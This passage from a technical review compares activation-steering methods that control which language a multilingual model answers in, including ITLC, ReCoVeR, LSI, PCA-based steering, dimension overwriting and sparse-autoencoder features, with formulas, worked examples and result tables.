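Holmström and colleagues found an extreme version of this pattern in Qwen3. They split the hidden states into the directions that hold 98% of the variance and the remaining directions, and trained a probe on each part to distinguish ten languages. At the layers where languages appeared most mixed, two directions held the 98%. A probe on those two did no better than chance, while a probe on the rest was 96–99% accurate. The middle layers therefore still encoded language, but in directions with little variance. If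 Qwen2.5-0.5B is similar, this would explain why language becomes much harder to identify from distances but only slightly harder to identify with a linear probe.

However, language is hardest to identify at the middle of the three Qwen layers tested, with either method. Languages whose sentences align more closely with the others are also harder to identify there. The correlation between a language's alignment and its nearest-neighbour score is −0.43 on FLORES-200 and −0.48 on NTREX-128, a collection of translated news. Lopo and colleagues therefore need the language signal in the middle to be weak enough to leave the meaning shared, but strong enough that there is something to change.

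### The contrast with LaBSE

LaBSE's last layer has lost much more information about the language. The linear probe's score falls to 70.9 and the nearest-neighbour score to 3.9. LaBSE's training rewards matching vectors for translations, and any trace of the language makes the match worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B still has to generate text, and it cannot predict the next word well without information about the language. Lopo and colleagues suggest that the language information left in Qwen's middle layer may determine the output language.

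The comparison also shows that mean cosine is a poor measure of language information. LaBSE's middle and last layers have almost the same mean cosine, 0.758 and 0.754, but nearest neighbours identify the language well at the middle layer and almost never at the last. Qwen's higher cosine does not mean it is better aligned than LaBSE, because the two models may differ in how similar unrelated sentences are.

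Lopo and colleagues also checked whether closer alignment goes with better performance across languages. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B two examples of a task in one language and tested it in others. The correlation between alignment and performance averaged 0.16 over four tasks, with 0.53 for recognising paraphrases and −0.14 for a test of everyday cause and effect. This weakly supports the idea that the model uses the shared middle-layer representation when it works across languages.

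### Readable does not mean used

A probe shows that a hidden state contains information about language, but later layers might not use it. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested this by changing the states directly. In Qwen3.5-2B, adding a vector along an English-to-Chinese direction at one layer produced output that was 99.4% Chinese characters. A random vector of the same length produced only 2.7%, so the effect came from the direction rather than from disturbing the state.

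When Srivastav removed the language component at an early or middle layer of the same model, Chinese output stayed close to its normal level. The model evidently had other sources for the language, such as other directions in the same state. An added vector can thus control the language even at a layer where the model does not depend on that direction alone, and ITLC requires only that the added vector work.

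### Steering the prompt, the answer or both

Lopo and colleagues tested this control with 200 questions in each of nine languages, using α = 1. To test steering out of English, they gave the model English questions, such as "What is investment banking?", without specifying the language of the answer. To test steering into English, they gave it questions in the other languages. The fastText classifier identified the language of each answer, which could be up to 50 tokens long.

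Steering was compared on the prompt only, on the generated tokens only, and on both. Steering only the prompt leaves the state of each new token unshifted, while steering only the generated tokens leaves the model drawing on a prompt still marked as English. Steering both avoids this mixture of shifted and unshifted states.

These are the shares of answers in the right language for the instruct model, the version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions:

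| Language | From English: prompt | From English: generated | From English: both | Into English: prompt | Into English: generated | Into English: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 90.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Thai | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turkish | 76% | 97.5% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Japanese | 85.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| French | 71% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
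| Spanish | 88.5% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arabic | 92.5% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Korean | 81% | 86.5% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 97% | 91.5% |
| Chinese | 64.5% | 68.5% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Average | 83.2% | 90.1% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 96.0% |

Steering both the prompt and the generated tokens works almost every time when switching out of English. It is the least reliable timing for switching into English, perhaps because a small push is enough and adding a vector at every position pushes too hard. Lopo and colleagues report an average of 87.6% for steering the base model, which has no instruction training, out of English using only the generated tokens. This is close to the instruct model's 90.1%.

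Chinese is the hardest target language unless both stretches are steered. Lopo and colleagues describe Chinese as low-resource, but that is unlikely to explain the difficulty in a model family made by Alibaba.

Giving a whole answer a single language label can hide a lot of mixing between languages. One of the French answers printed in the paper begins "Eh bien, Je vais leave comission de monself" and continues with more English. The scores also don't measure whether an answer makes sense.

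### Reducing language confusion

The second test used the cross-lingual part of the benchmark by Marchisio and colleagues, with answers of up to 256 tokens in 14 languages. The prompts are in English and already specify the output language, so steering reinforces an instruction instead of replacing it. The scores below are LCPR, which combines the line-level and word-level pass rates.

| Set-up | Base model | Instruct model |
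|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 29.4 | 38.8 |
| With question-and-answer or chat template | 44.7 | 63.0 |
| With five worked examples | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| ITLC, prompt only (α = 0.8) | 65.7 | 76.1 |
| ITLC, generated only (α = 0.6) | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| ITLC, both (α = 0.5) | 78.9 | 81.5 |

For the base model, steering both stretches scores 22 points higher than putting five examples in the prompt. For the instruct model, adding examples to the chat template barely raises the score, while steering raises it by 18.5 points. Steering requires access to the model's hidden states, but it avoids taking up space in every prompt with examples.

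Nearly all of the base model's gain comes from producing fewer whole lines in the wrong language. When both stretches are steered, its line-level pass rate rises from 19.8% to 85.1%, while its word-level pass rate rises only from 73.5% to 77.2%. When only the generated stretch is steered, the word-level rate falls to 67.7%. The word-level rate counts only answers that pass the line test, and many more answers pass that test with steering, so the word-level rates with and without steering are based on different sets of answers.

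The languages that started lowest gained a lot but did not all catch up. Korean rose from 10.4 to 78.1, Japanese from 12.5 to 62.2 and Hindi from 5.5 to 50.1. Arabic, which started at 30.0, reached 96.2.

Lopo and colleagues chose the three strengths by trying ten values for each timing on the base model with the same benchmark, so the base model's scores are the best of ten on the test itself. This probably inflates the main result only slightly, since strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 also scored above 75 when both stretches were steered. The researchers reused the chosen strengths for the instruct model, so its score of 81.5 is a fairer estimate. When the question is already in the target language, the same steering lowers the base model's score.

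All these results come from one model family at one size, half a billion parameters, which Lopo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A model this small often ignores instructions about which language to use, so steering has many errors to correct. Without steering, Llama 3.1 achieved a cross-lingual line-level pass rate of 81.4% in the original benchmark, not far below that of the steered base model. Larger models may therefore gain less from steering, and the results on Qwen2.5-0.5B don't establish whether vectors built the same way would work as well in them.

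### Vectors from the base model work in the instruct model

Lopo and colleagues got the instruct model's score of 81.5 with vectors computed in the base model. The instruct model's own vectors scored 81.0. The base vectors were also slightly better for prompt-only steering (76.1 against 73.3) and generated-only steering (75.6 against 74.0). The base model scored 78.9 with its own vectors and 76.1 with the instruct model's.

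Further training changes a model's hidden states, so this was not a foregone conclusion. One possible reason is that δ is a difference. If the training moves the class means of all languages by the same vector t, the change cancels:

(μ(target) + t) − (μ(source) + t) = μ(target) − μ(source)

Instruction training would make the base model's vectors wrong only if it changed some languages differently from others. Lopo and colleagues conclude that it preserves the languages' relative positions, at least in Qwen2.5. They also suggest that the base vectors do better because base training emphasizes multilingual text more. The differences range from about half a point to three points, and they may not hold for other models because only one pair was compared.

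The result means that a user can apply one set of vectors to several versions of a model. It does not extend to unrelated models, whose hidden states do not share a set of directions even when they have the same number of entries.

### Only one layer was tried

Lopo and colleagues measured cosines and language identification at three layers but steered only at the middle one. Their results show that steering there works, but not whether another layer would work better. One could test their argument by steering at each layer in turn, choosing strengths that give the same share of answers in the right language, and comparing how well the answers preserve meaning. If they are right, steering at the middle layers should preserve it best.

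Even then, the argument would support a broad region rather than a single layer. Similarity between hidden states stays high over a long stretch of the network in most of the models that Holmström and colleagues examined, and the layer halfway through has no special status within that stretch.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Srivastav found that steering at a single layer worked in all seven models tested, but the best layer varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which steers at every layer, left out one layer at a time and found that the bottom and top layers mattered more than the middle ones. But that experiment measured control over the language, and the layer that gives the most control may not best preserve the meaning.

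## The case for plain language means at every layer

ReCoVeR (Reducing Language Confusion in Vector Representations) adds plain language means at every layer of the model, so it needs neither LDA nor a choice of layer. Hannah Sterz, Fabian David Schmidt, Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić proposed it in *ReCoVeR the Target Language* and tested it on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 4 to 16 times the size of the model Lopo and colleagues used for ITLC. They checked whether steered answers were correct as well as in the right language.

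### One vector per language and layer

Like ITLC, ReCoVeR averages the token states of each FLORES-200 sentence and then averages these by language, but it does so at every layer. The resulting class mean v_l of language l still includes the average content of the sentences, which Sterz and colleagues estimate by averaging over all languages:

c = average of v_l over all languages

r_l = v_l − c

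If the user writes in the language wanted for the answer, ReCoVeR adds the target's vector, scaled to length α:

h' = h + α r_target / |r_target|

If the prompt is in a different language, the method also subtracts that language's vector:

h' = h + α (r_target − r_source) / |r_target − r_source|

The content term has no effect in the second formula, because it cancels:

r_target − r_source = (v_target − c) − (v_source − c) = v_target − v_source

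For cross-lingual control, ReCoVeR applies DiffMean at every layer, using that layer's own means and scaling the difference between them to a fixed length. ITLC starts from the same difference but projects it onto the LDA space and adds it at only one layer.

An invented example with three languages and two entries per state shows where the content term does matter. The average of the three class means is c = (6, 1).

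| Language | Class mean v | v − c |
|---|---|---|
| English | (5, −3) | (−1, −4) |
| French | (8, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Japanese | (5, 5) | (−1, 4) |

The difference from English to French is (3, 4), with or without subtracting c. Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting c changes the direction a lot for a Japanese user who wants a Japanese answer. The raw mean (5, 5) would raise both entries equally, although Japanese is below average in the first. After the subtraction, the vector is (−1, 4), which lowers the first entry slightly and raises the second, where Japanese is well above average.

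Sterz and colleagues call c the content, but it contains everything the languages' average states have in common. That presumably includes the shared direction that makes even unrelated sentences look similar in the middle layers.

Scaling every vector to the same length discards the distance between languages. In the example, the English and French means are 5 apart and the English and Japanese means are 8 apart. Setting α = 5 would move the average English state onto the French mean but leave it 3 short of the Japanese mean. In ITLC, α = 1 covers the whole distance in LDA coordinates for every pair, as long as the mask does not interfere.

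ReCoVeR makes it easy to add languages, because each class mean depends only on texts in that language. Someone using LDA or a trained probe has to refit it for all languages. A new language shifts c, but only slightly because c averages about 200 languages, and the shift cancels out in target-minus-source vectors.

The vectors also reflect known relationships between languages. When Sterz and colleagues grouped the last-layer vectors by similarity, the four Romance languages tended to cluster in all three models, and Spanish and Portuguese were consistently the closest pair. Script seems to matter too, since Llama's vectors for Chinese and Japanese were close although the languages are unrelated. Qwen's vector for Chinese, though, was closer to those for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil.

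### Strength and restored length

Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict between adding enough of the vector to change the language and changing the hidden states as little as possible so that the model does not produce nonsense. They chose α on 600 machine-translated examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. They picked the settings with the best LPR after ruling out any that produced unreadable text, such as one repeated word. They ran the final tests on other data, whereas Lopo and colleagues chose ITLC's strengths on the test benchmark itself.

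| Model | α for an answer in another language | α for an answer in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2 | 0.5 |

These strengths apply at each layer. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so 32 additions of 0.2 in Llama could sum to 6.4 if the vectors all pointed the same way and nothing cancelled or rescaled them.

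In an optional last step, which Sterz and colleagues call restoring the norm, the method rescales the steered state to the length it had before the addition. Suppose a token in the English-to-French example has the state (4, −3), which has length 5. Adding the vector with α = 2 gives (5.2, −1.4), which has length 5.39. Multiplying by 5/5.39 restores the length to 5 and gives (4.83, −1.30). Rescaling also undoes a little of the steering. The state's component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) rises from 0 to 2 after the addition, then falls to 1.86 after rescaling.

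Sterz and colleagues suspected that restoring the length would help prevent collapse. Their search over settings kept this step in five of the six cases in the table, all except Gemma 2 answering in another language. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the step more directly in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They steered seven models for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at a single layer, three quarters of the way through the network. Addition gave very similar results with and without rescaling at all strengths.

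Rescaling leaves the direction of the state unchanged, and models such as Llama normalise the length of a state before each block, so the next block receives almost the same input with or without rescaling. But it does change how much the outputs of later layers count relative to the state they are added to. At high steering strengths, keeping the original length could do harm. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned each state to a fixed angle towards the steering direction, letting its length grow by 20% cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8.

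Repeating the step at every layer could have a larger effect than doing it once. If α is a tenth of the state's length and the added vector is at right angles to the state, each rescaling shrinks what was already there by about 0.5%. Over Qwen's 28 layers, that adds up to 13%. Aparin and Gaintseva found that hidden-state lengths vary much more in Gemma 2 than in Llama or Qwen. This variation may be related to the exception in the search by Sterz and colleagues, but neither study tested the connection.

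ReCoVeR skips the first token, both when computing the means and when steering. Sterz and colleagues assume that this token, which only marks the start of the text, carries little information about the language. Aparin and Gaintseva report that its states also have unusual lengths in Llama and Qwen. ReCoVeR applies the same vector to all other tokens. Sterz and colleagues originally planned a separate vector for each token position, but this lowered LPR in four of six comparisons, by up to 4.6 points.

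### ReCoVeR+, the trained variant

ReCoVeR+ adds a learned correction to the steered state. Two small matrices, A and B, take the unsteered state and the two language vectors, compress them to 32 numbers and expand these into a vector of full size:

h(corrected) = h' + AB[h; r_target; r_source]

Sterz and colleagues trained it on 4,400 prompts and responses from Tulu 3, an instruction-tuning dataset, after GPT-4o had translated them into combinations of 18 languages. They kept Italian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese out of the training data to test whether the correction carries over to new languages, and for LPR it generally does.

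ReCoVeR+ uses one formula for both settings because it subtracts only 0.9 times the source vector. If the source and target are the same language, a tenth of r_target remains, and scaling it to length α gives the same vector as scaling r_target itself to that length.

### LSI and the objection to masks

The main rival in the tests was language steering at inference (LSI), which Xie Yunfan, Lixin Zou and colleagues proposed in *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-Time Intervention* (2025). As Sterz and colleagues describe it, LSI involves three steps:

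- A linear probe learns to identify the language from hidden states, and its weights determine a mask M_l that keeps the entries most relevant to language l.
- The model reads each prompt twice, once with only an instruction in the target language and once with a worked example added. The masked difference between the two states, averaged over many prompts, is the language vector.
- While the model runs, LSI adds this vector to the hidden states, multiplied by a strength γ.

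Marchisio and colleagues found that examples in the target language reduce language confusion, so LSI is in effect an attempt to reproduce an example's effect without putting one in the prompt. The resulting vector mainly counteracts the model's tendency to fall back on English, and it has no term for the language of the prompt.

Sterz and colleagues found that LSI made answers less accurate, and they believe the mask is the cause. They argue that changing only some entries makes a steered state less like the states the layer normally produces, which disrupts the rest of the model. They did not test this explanation. The example above shows how it could work. Moving the average English state to the French mean changes both entries, from (5, −3) to (8, 1). If the mask leaves the first entry unchanged, the state ends up at (5, 1), which matches none of the three means.

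However, an unmasked vector that covers only half the distance also lands between the means, at (6.5, −1). A masked vector is shorter than the full one, so it moves the state less at the same multiplier. Whether the masked or the unmasked vector produces more unusual states depends on how a language's states scatter around their mean.

LSI also computes its vector differently from ReCoVeR, leaves out the source language and does not scale the vector to a fixed length. Any of these differences could explain the lower accuracy. A proper test would apply ReCoVeR's vectors with and without a mask, scaled to equal length, and compare the accuracy of the answers.

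The objection applies less directly to ITLC, whose mask removes LDA coordinates rather than entries of the hidden state. The vector ITLC adds generally changes all 896 entries, but it lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, so a version of the objection still applies. Sterz and colleagues did not test ITLC.

### Answers in the right language

The table shows results for cross-lingual prompts, which include an instruction to answer in a different language. The first column of scores is from the benchmark by Marchisio and colleagues, where all the cross-lingual prompts are in English. The other two are from MultiQ, a collection of questions in 137 languages. Sterz and colleagues used its questions in German, Basque, Farsi, French, Swahili, Turkish and Chinese, with the instruction "Answer in X!" written in the same language as the question.

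| Model | Method | Confusion benchmark, LPR | MultiQ, LPR | MultiQ, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 91.0 | 33.1 | 16.6 |
| | LSI | 92.9 | 33.4 | 13.8 |
| | ReCoVeR | 97.9 | 93.7 | 25.4 |
| | ReCoVeR+ | 97.0 | 91.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 92.3 | 58.0 | 27.8 |
| | LSI | 91.4 | 53.4 | 23.8 |
| | ReCoVeR | 95.2 | 88.1 | 32.1 |
| | ReCoVeR+ | 97.0 | 90.9 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 | None | 81.8 | 35.7 | 17.9 |
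| | LSI | 80.0 | 41.0 | 14.3 |
| | ReCoVeR | 94.5 | 76.1 | 27.4 |
| | ReCoVeR+ | 96.6 | 83.0 | 29.4 |

With English prompts, ReCoVeR removes about three quarters of Llama's errors, 70% of Gemma's and a little over a third of Qwen's. Llama's score for Japanese rises from 78.2 to 97.6. The Indonesian score barely rises in Llama (89.3 to 90.1) and falls slightly in Qwen (87.3 to 86.0), perhaps because the automatic classifier confuses Indonesian with the closely related Malay.

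The gains are much larger on MultiQ because the unsteered models do badly there. When given a question in Turkish and told to answer in German, they often answer in Turkish. LSI barely helps Llama and makes Qwen worse, as expected, since its vector is designed to counter English. ReCoVeR instead subtracts the vector for whichever language the prompt is in.

These percentages may not be comparable with those from other studies. Sterz and colleagues describe LPR as a share of lines, whereas Marchisio and colleagues count whole responses. If each of ten responses had five lines, with one line in English, counting lines would give 80% and counting responses would give 0%. This difference may partly explain why Llama 3.1 starts at 91.0 here but scored 81.4 in the original benchmark.

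Sterz and colleagues also write that ReCoVeR maintains or improves the word-level pass rate. On cross-lingual prompts this holds for Llama (94.7 to 96.7) and roughly for Qwen (94.3 to 94.0), but Gemma drops from 94.5 to 92.0. Gemma's score falls furthest in Japanese, from 98.7 to 83.6. As with ITLC, many more answers count toward this score with steering, and the added answers may contain more stray words.

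Steering adds to the effect of examples in the prompt. With five examples, it raises LPR from 94.3 to 98.1 in Llama and from 92.3 to 97.9 in Qwen. In Gemma, the examples alone lower LPR to 76.1, and ReCoVeR raises it to 94.8.

The method also works when the prompt does not name a language, although Qwen then needs α = 2 and Gemma α = 4. In Llama and Gemma, steering alone was more effective than an instruction alone. For Llama, the paper reports an unchanged α = 1 in this test, which conflicts with the 0.2 in its list of settings.

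ReCoVeR does little when the user wants an answer in the language of the prompt. Llama and Qwen already score above 98 on the monolingual part of the confusion benchmark, so they have little room to improve. Gemma answers Chinese prompts in Chinese only 57.5% of the time without steering, 56.5% with ReCoVeR, and 93.0% with ReCoVeR+. The fixed vector for a single language seems weaker than the target-minus-source vector, though the steering strength used for Gemma was also four times lower in this setting.

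All three models date from 2024, but language directions still work in newer ones. Srivastav switched the output language of Gemma 4 and of Qwen 3.5 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though by steering one layer at a time.

### Correct answers

Accuracy on MultiQ rises along with LPR partly because Sterz and colleagues count a correct answer only if it is also in the requested language. GPT-4o judges whether the answer is correct. One of their examples is a German question about which star is closest to Earth, with French as the requested language. The unsteered model answers Proxima Centauri, in German. Even the correct answer, the Sun, would have scored nothing in German. The steered model answers correctly, though in clumsy French.

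Accuracy therefore depends on two things:

accuracy = share in the right language × share of those that are correct

Dividing accuracy by LPR gives a rough estimate of the share of answers in the right language that are also correct. For Llama, this share falls from 50% without steering to 27% with ReCoVeR, for Qwen from 48% to 36%, and for Gemma from 50% to 36%. If Llama's share had stayed at 50%, its accuracy after steering would have been about 47% instead of 25.4%.

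This fall could occur even if steering does not damage answers. The questions that models already answered in the right language may have been easier, and some of the answers that steering moved into the right language may have been wrong before steering. Grading the unsteered answers for correctness, whatever their language, would show how much of the fall comes from steering.

In a few languages accuracy falls outright:

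| Model and answer language | LPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Basque | 48.1 → 92.1 | 16.2 → 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1, Swahili | 38.6 → 72.4 | 22.2 → 13.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, Farsi | 55.9 → 97.2 | 19.4 → 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, English | 94.8 → 93.2 | 60.8 → 57.9 |

Every answer that scored before steering was both correct and in the right language. The total can fall only if some of those answers stop scoring, so harder questions cannot explain these cases. For Swahili, at least 9 in every 100 questions scored before steering and failed after it, or about 40% of the questions Llama had got right.

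The damage from steering is easier to isolate when the model already used the right language, because steering then has little to correct. In English, Qwen loses 2.9 points and Gemma loses 0.5, from 48.8 to 48.3. But English may be an easy target, since Srivastav found that steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it.

CrossSum, a set of news articles to be summarised in another language, allows a similar comparison for Spanish. Without ReCoVeR, Llama already wrote all its summaries of English articles in Spanish, and adding ReCoVeR left their ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, at 0.29. For Spanish articles to be summarised in French, ReCoVeR raised the score from 0.17 to 0.23, but it also raised the share of summaries written in French from 0% to 100%, and French summaries naturally share more words with a French reference.

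The difference between ReCoVeR and LSI is clearest on MultiQ questions that the model should answer in the language of the question. LPR is above 90 with or without steering, so the requested language has little influence on the score:

| Model | No steering | LSI | ReCoVeR | ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 64.4 | 52.8 | 61.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 38.5 | 34.8 | 38.3 | 47.4 |

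LSI lowers Llama's and Qwen's scores by more than ten points each. ReCoVeR lowers Llama's by about three and barely changes those of the other two models. This supports the claim that plain means do less harm than LSI, but Llama was steered here at only a quarter of the strength used for cross-lingual prompts. The gains from ReCoVeR+ are harder to attribute to steering, because its training on thousands of instructions and responses may also have taught the models to answer better.

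Sterz and colleagues also tested Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, translated into five languages. Accuracy with ReCoVeR differed from the unsteered model's by at most 0.4 points, in Spanish, where it fell from 55.3 to 54.9. The model had to give only the chosen option, so the test shows that steering left its choice of answer largely intact. Writing a correct explanation in Swahili requires much more from the steered states, and Llama's accuracy fell most on written answers in Swahili.

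## The case for late layers and sparse features

ReCoVeR changes every entry of the hidden state at every layer. Other researchers argue that a much smaller change is enough, because a model determines its output language near the end of the network or represents it in only a few dimensions or features.

Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict at an intermediate layer by comparing that layer's hidden state with the token vectors as if it were the final one. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, applied the lens to Llama 2 13B, a mostly English model with 40 layers. By layer 22, the content of the answer appeared in English words, and the target language appeared only later. Between layer 22 and the last layer, most of the 5,120 dimensions changed little, while a small set changed a lot. The same set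 changed most when they started the comparison from later layers.

Other studies also find that a small number of components represent language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* reports that small groups of neurons help a model keep track of the intended language. In Llama 3.1 8B, *LangFIR* removed two features per language from the hidden state at one layer at a time. This made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on other languages. The effect was generally larger in later layers, but removing the English features made hardly any difference.

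### A language direction from total variance

Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev steer only the last two layers, which are layers 27 and 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layers 15 and 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. As Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, explain, they find the language direction by principal component analysis (PCA). They run 200 sentences through the model in English and in one other language, pool the states of all tokens at a layer, and subtract the overall mean m. The first principal component v is the direction of length 1 along which the pooled states vary most:

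v maximises the sum over all tokens of (v · (h − m))²

Unlike LDA, PCA does not use the language labels. It maximises the sum of the variance within languages and the variance between their means, rather than the ratio of the second to the first.

In the earlier two-language example, the difference in means is (2, 1) and the variances within each language are 4 and 1. With equally many states per language, the top PCA direction is roughly (1, 0.13), which mostly follows the noisy first entry. Only 22% of the variance along it comes from the difference between the languages. The table shows the angle between each method's direction and the first axis, and what happens if the languages are five times as far apart.

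| Method | Original gap | Gap five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 7° | 24° |
| DiffMean | 27° | 27° |
| LDA | 63° | 63° |

PCA therefore finds a language direction only where the gap between languages is large compared with other variation. Goncharov and colleagues argue that parallel text ensures this by keeping the meaning constant. But parallel text only balances meaning across languages, and the sentences and tokens within each language still differ.

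PCA works better in late layers, because each language's states cluster more sharply there than in early layers. In the final layer, a classifier that used only the position along v distinguished English from Chinese, Spanish, Russian or Hindi with 96–100% accuracy.

### Reversing the language component

To steer, Goncharov and colleagues measure each token's position p along the language direction and change it in proportion:

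p = (h − m) · v

h' = h + s p v

The new position is (1 + s)p. Setting s = −1 removes the language component, and values below −1 move the state to the opposite side of the mean. The best values lay between −2.2 and −5, with one exception, so removing the component was not enough. In Llama, the best value for Spanish was −3.7, which moves a state at p = 2 to p = −5.4. This shift grows with a token's distance from the mean, whereas ITLC and ReCoVeR add the same vector to every token they steer.

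The formula also moves a state from p = −2, on the English side, to p = +5.4, on the Spanish side. The steered text still stayed mostly in English, and the formula alone does not explain why.

The exception was Hindi in Qwen, where the best value was +5. Goncharov and colleagues attribute this to a reversed PCA direction, but v appears twice in the formula, so replacing it with −v changes nothing. A value of +5 multiplies p by six, which pushes each state further to the side it is already on. The component probably failed to capture the switch between English and Hindi in this model. Steering increased the overlap between the model's 50 most likely tokens and those it predicted for English text only from 11.2% to 11.7%.

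Goncharov and colleagues tested how well steering brings a model back to English. They cut 2,467 TED talk excerpts to 20 words each and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate the second half of each. They compared the model's next-token probabilities with those it gives for the all-English excerpt, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Steering reduced the divergence by 24% to 55%, depending on the model and language.

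They also had Llama write 100-token continuations of 500 excerpts per language. The last two columns show the share of those tokens that were not in English. This share was 2% after all-English excerpts.

| Second language | KL divergence | Non-English tokens, unsteered | Non-English tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.05 → 4.77 | 64% | 3% |
| Spanish | 6.52 → 3.48 | 62% | 23% |
| Russian | 7.77 → 3.49 | 59% | 2% |
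| Hindi | 8.06 → 6.13 | 81% | 4% |

With Hindi, the model wrote almost entirely in English after steering, yet its predictions remained far from those for the English original. Nonsense also counts as English in the token count. For example, one steered continuation of a Russian excerpt repeats "first year of the" over and over. Goncharov and colleagues report that small changes in s can turn fluent text into such repetition. They did not test whether steering preserves meaning, and they tried only two small models.

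### Overwriting a few hundred dimensions

Zhong and colleagues replace part of the hidden state instead of adding to it. They choose which dimensions to replace in one of two ways, each using 50 sentences from FLORES-200:

- With parallel text, they compare the target language's mean state in the final layer with the English mean.
- With text in the target language only, they compare its mean state in the final layer with its mean at an intermediate layer.

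In both cases they keep the K dimensions with the largest absolute differences. While the model runs, they overwrite these dimensions at one layer with the target language's final-layer mean μ, multiplied by α:

- h'[i] = α μ[i], if dimension i is among the K selected
- h'[i] = h[i], otherwise

They set K to 400, out of 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions. The values come from the final layer, but the overwriting often happens at an earlier layer. In Llama 2 7B, overwriting worked best at layer 19 of 32 with α = 0.4. Hidden states grow with depth, so the final-layer values have to be scaled down for use in earlier layers.

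To see how overwriting differs from adding, suppose three tokens have different values in one selected dimension and the target value is 3.

| Token | Original | After adding 2 | After overwriting with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Adding to a dimension keeps the differences between tokens, but overwriting it erases them and anything else the dimension represented. However, overwriting needs no vector for the source language and always reaches the chosen value. Sterz and colleagues object that masks make a state less natural by changing only some of its entries, and that objection applies here too.

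As Zhong and colleagues increased K, the number of dimensions they overwrote, more answers came out in the right language, but the answers' BLEU score fell. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

Some of the 400 dimensions may have little to do with a particular language, because comparing two layers picks up everything that changes with depth, including changes common to all languages. In Llama 2 7B, the sets chosen this way for French and Japanese share 88 dimensions, while two random sets of 400 would share about 39. The sets chosen with and without parallel text agree on 44.6% of their dimensions at K = 400 and on 77.6% at K = 50, which suggests a core of fewer than 400 dimensions.

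The main test asks the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, so steering has to supply the language. The table gives the share of outputs in the right language, followed by their BLEU score, averaged over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The comparison method, from Tang and colleagues (2024), switches individual feed-forward neurons on or off. Zhong and colleagues did not run it on the two newer models.

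| Model | Neurons | Overwriting, one language | Overwriting, parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.3% / 21.8 | 91.1% / 18.3 | 92.6% / 17.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.7% / 22.4 | 96.9% / 16.7 | 96.3% / 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 93.9% / 20.7 | 76.8% / 10.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | – | 55.6% / 16.5 | 61.7% / 17.3 |

Overwriting produces the right language more often in both Llama 2 models, but with lower BLEU scores. The scores cover only outputs in the right language, so the two methods are scored on different sentences. At high strengths the translations became too literal. In one Chinese example, the "chain" in "chain store" became a physical chain.

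Zhong and colleagues attribute the poor result for Llama 3.1 with parallel text to settings carried over from Llama 2 7B. Aya 23 wrote Chinese only 22.8% of the time with either version. Steering also did badly on a harder task, where the model read an English passage and had to answer questions about it in another language. Llama 2 13B scored an F1 of about 27 with steering, compared with 68.2 when it answered in English without steering. Part of this drop comes from the task itself, because only an English answer can be copied from the passage.

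### Features found with random tokens

A single dimension can take part in representing many things, so *LangFIR*, by Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, looks for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break each hidden state into a few active directions, called features, chosen from many thousands, and to rebuild the state from them. Because few features are active at once, each often matches something recognisable, such as punctuation or German text. In symbols:

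f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f show how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column d_j of W_dec is the direction of feature j.

Many features that are active in German text are also active in every other language. To filter them out, Wong and colleagues use sequences of random tokens in place of text in other languages. The method has four steps:

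- Collect 100 sentences in the target language, and for each one draw a random sequence of about as many tokens from the vocabulary.
- Run both sets through the model and the autoencoder, and average each feature's activity over every sequence.
- Keep the features that are active in at least a share τ of the sentences, then discard those that are also active in at least a share τ of the random sequences.
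- Multiply the direction of each remaining feature by its mean activity over the sentences, and add up the results for the k most active features.

The last step gives the steering vector:

v = sum over the selected features j of (mean of f_j) × d_j

The method scales v to length 1, multiplies it by α and adds it to the last token's state at one layer each time the model generates a token.

In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five features per language typically pass the filter, and even one can steer well. Without the filter, the share of outputs in the right language was about 18 times lower.

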